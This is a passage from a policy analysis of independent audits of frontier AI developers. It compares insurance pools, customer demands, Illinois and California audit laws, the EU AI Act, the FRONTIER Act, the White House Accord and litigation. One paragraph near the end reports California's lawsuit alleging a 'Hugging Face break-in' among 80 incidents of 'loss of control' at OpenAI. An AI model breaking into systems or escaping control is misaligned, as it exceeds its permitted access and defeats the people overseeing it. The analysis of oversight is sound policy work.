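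American nuclear operators extend their insurance by sharing liability for large accidents. Each plant carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors must contribute, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Every operator can therefore lose money from an accident at another company's plant. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to demand good verification of each other. It would still fall far short of $1 trillion, so someone other than insurers would have to pay for checks on the most extreme risks.

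### Customers that demand an audit

A large customer can make an audit a condition of buying. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that companies adopting AI include independent verification in their purchasing rules. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do the same, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to renew its contract until an outside verifier confirms how often the model gives dangerous medical advice.

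Customers could pay for the audit, but each would prefer to let another do it. If a $2 million audit were worth $100,000 to each of 100 customers, it would be worth $10 million in total, yet no single customer would buy it. Twenty of them could split the cost and break even. Computer security already avoids much of this problem, because a company can buy one standard security audit and show the report to all its customers. But the audited company then chooses and pays the auditor again, so customers would have to insist on a verifier that they or an independent body had picked.

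The hospital group may also have little interest in safeguards against weapons design, and a model that the developer uses only internally has no outside customers. A customer that has built its products around one developer's model may accept a weak report because switching would cost more than the extra assurance is worth to it.

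## What current laws and agreements require, and who bears the cost

Insurers and customers have little reason to pay for checks on the worst risks, so these checks depend largely on the law. Legislators can require audits, license auditors, or fund audits, and can do any of these without the others. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but it won't license or pay the auditors. California will approve verifiers but won't require anyone to hire them. The European Commission can test a model at public expense, but the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to arrange outside evaluations.

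The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Unclear" marks terms that the sources cited here do not settle.

| Law or agreement | Status | Is an outside check mandatory? | Who pays the verifier | Who chooses it | Independence required | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Developer | Developer | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to results | None for audits |
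| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | No | The company assessed may pay | Whoever hires it | Free of the company's control; fee not tied to results | No appropriation |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 2029 | No | Unclear | Unclear | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity | Registry runs on auditors' fees |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot | Unclear | Unclear | State selects up to five eligible bodies | Unclear | Unclear |
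| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in effect from January 2027 | No | – | – | – | None for audits |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Only if the Commission decides to test a model | Commission | Commission | Commission may appoint independent experts | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Developer | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | None for audits |
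| FRONTIER Act, July version | In a House committee; sponsor revising it | Yes | Apparently the developer | Developer, from licensed bodies at the top tier | Independence from the AI industry for licensed bodies | None listed |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | Yes, every six months | Apparently the developer | Developer, from licensed bodies | Unclear | Reportedly $100 million a year for CAISI |
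| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | Signatory | Signatory | "Independent" | None |

### The duty to be audited in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits start a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

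Every year, such a developer must hire a third party that has experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the third party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The Act also has no cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

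The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own published framework. But the developer writes that framework. If it promises extra safeguards only once a model can design a new virus without human help, the auditor could confirm full compliance even if the model already gave dangerous help to trained biologists. The Act does require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which might reveal that nobody had the authority to stop a release.

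The rules on access and publication are stronger than those in OpenAI's agreements with its assessors. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to work on the premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, even if it is unfavorable. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they may learn little more than the public does.

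The fines are very small. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The four-month assessment estimated earlier would cost $0.9 million, so a developer might pay hardly more for skipping its first audit than for having it. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about 80 minutes of sales. Bad publicity will probably do more than these fines to make large developers comply.

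Illinois will also charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. This resembles a small pooled levy, except that none of the money goes to auditors. If the state later decides to choose and pay the auditors itself, it will already have a way to collect money from developers.

### Licenses to audit in California and Connecticut

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what an organization must do to be designated an independent verification organization (IVO) and when to suspend one. The law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. IVOs may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", and must report changes in their funding that affect their independence.

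A developer might still commission an audit to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the victim could still show that the safeguards were poor. That seems better than giving audited companies immunity, which would make a lenient auditor extremely valuable. But an unfavorable audit may be relevant too, so a developer that suspects a serious fault could decide it is safer not to commission one.

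The second law creates a registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

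Registration fees will fund the registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency estimated its costs under the 2025 version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 25 firms registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $200,000 a year before auditing anyone. The final version may cost less to run, but high fees could keep out the small specialist evaluators that the field needs.

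Connecticut passed a pilot program in May 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Virginia has told a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

New York's RAISE Act requires neither audits nor licensed auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws of this kind make developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The law will give outsiders more claims to check, but nobody is required to check them.

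### The European Commission's power to test

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

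The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip outside testing if a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through it, or if they look for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

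The Commission can also demand documents from a developer and, if these don't settle whether the developer has complied, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. Developers have to provide access, which can include source code. The Commission chooses and pays the verifier for these tests, and a developer that dislikes the result cannot end the arrangement.

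Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds for a fine. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers are the strongest in the table, but the Act doesn't set a minimum number of tests, so how well they deter violations depends on how often the Commission uses them. The Commission was slow to hire staff to supervise online platforms, even though it could pay them with fees from the companies, and people who can test frontier models are harder to find.

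### Two proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits every six months and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. CAISI could have spent that money on licensing and its own tests, but developers would still have had to hire the IVOs.

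The draft also included a liability shield for IVOs, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A shield could attract firms that fear a ruinous lawsuit if they miss a fault. But it would also reduce what a lenient auditor stands to lose, which makes it risky when developers choose their auditors.

The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two levels of checking. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO and give it access to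 their records at any time.

Only this second group would face a six-month cycle. The developer would choose its IVO, but the IVO would send its results to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Developers would have less chance to negotiate the wording before the government saw it.

The IVO's task would also be much harder than the Illinois auditor's, because it would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one. A license would help only if the government were willing to revoke it. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists misrepresentation and loss of independence among the grounds for revocation.

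Unlike OpenAI's current assessors, an IVO would be backed by a government agency. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A violation worth $50 million to the developer would stop being profitable after 50 days if the government discovered it and imposed the maximum fine from the first day.

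The bill's summary describes a new Commerce Department official who would license the IVOs, but includes no appropriation or levy to pay for the work. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes this part of the bill. An understaffed office would struggle to inspect the verifiers and would probably be slow to remove bad ones.

The audit duties in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act apply only above a minimum revenue, so both would also leave out a start-up that spends $5 billion on training but hasn't yet sold much. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them.

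The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

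If a federal law passes, Illinois's agency can let developers comply with the state's law by following the federal rules, as long as those rules require audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer might then need only one audit.

### The White House Accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Nvidia signed the one-page Accord of September 29, 2026. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and President Trump called it "morally binding", CNBC reports. No agency can fine a company for ignoring it. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might face a claim for deception, but that claim would not penalize the failure to hire one.

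The later agreement to hire an auditor by December 31 adds a deadline, which at least makes the promise easier to check. It remains unclear what the auditor must see or publish. ITPro reports that OpenAI already says its four November assessments support its commitments under the Accord. If such narrow assessments count, a signatory could keep its promise without letting anyone verify its most important claims.

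### Mandates or self-policing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that legal mandates are needed to change the balance of power between developers and evaluators. A mandate would help because developers could no longer refuse all evaluators. They could still reject any particular one, however, so an evaluator known for being strict would gain less than the profession as a whole.

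In a related argument for licensing, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom (2026) also argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competition between licensed verifiers would keep improving their methods. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so it has a stake in the idea. Competition improves audits only if whoever chooses the auditor wants a good audit. Credit rating agencies also competed, and banks rewarded the ones that gave higher ratings.

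Some developers also want a mandate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements, but that California could help set the rules until Congress acts.

Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to slow an industry that is driving economic growth. One advantage of voluntary checks is that companies can change them quickly as testing methods improve, while a law passed now could require auditors to certify things that nobody yet knows how to measure. Some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its rules on sharing data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

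Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. This argument is stronger against differing state laws on many uses of AI than against audits of a few very large developers.

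CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides very little information about audits.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks states should be free to try different approaches and objects to a three-year federal override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Illinois's first audits could provide useful evidence by showing what developers pay, how much they redact and whether any auditor reports a serious violation.

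The case for a mandate is stronger than the case for relying on the Accord, mainly because careless developers are the least likely to volunteer. But plants in Gujarat were legally required for years to hire auditors, and those auditors still falsely reported many pollution readings as within legal limits. The Illinois law has the same weakness, because developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody has to recheck the work.

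### What a lawsuit can add

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that invited assessors cannot get. If the case goes far enough, the state's lawyers can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath. METR's investigators had to rely on what OpenAI agreed to show them. The state also pays its own lawyers and decides what to pursue, so OpenAI does not control their fees or future work.

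But a lawsuit can take years, by which time the developer may have replaced the models involved several times. A settlement could also keep much of the evidence from the public. Prosecutors need some sign that something went wrong, so a broken safeguard that nobody has yet exploited is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, although an auditor might find it in a few hours.

The threat of a lawsuit can still make developers more careful, especially where the fines for skipping an audit are as low as in Illinois. Audits can also make lawsuits more effective by creating records. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they offer the model and for five years afterwards. If the model later causes serious harm, the state's lawyers could ask a court for the redacted parts and find out whether an auditor had warned the company.
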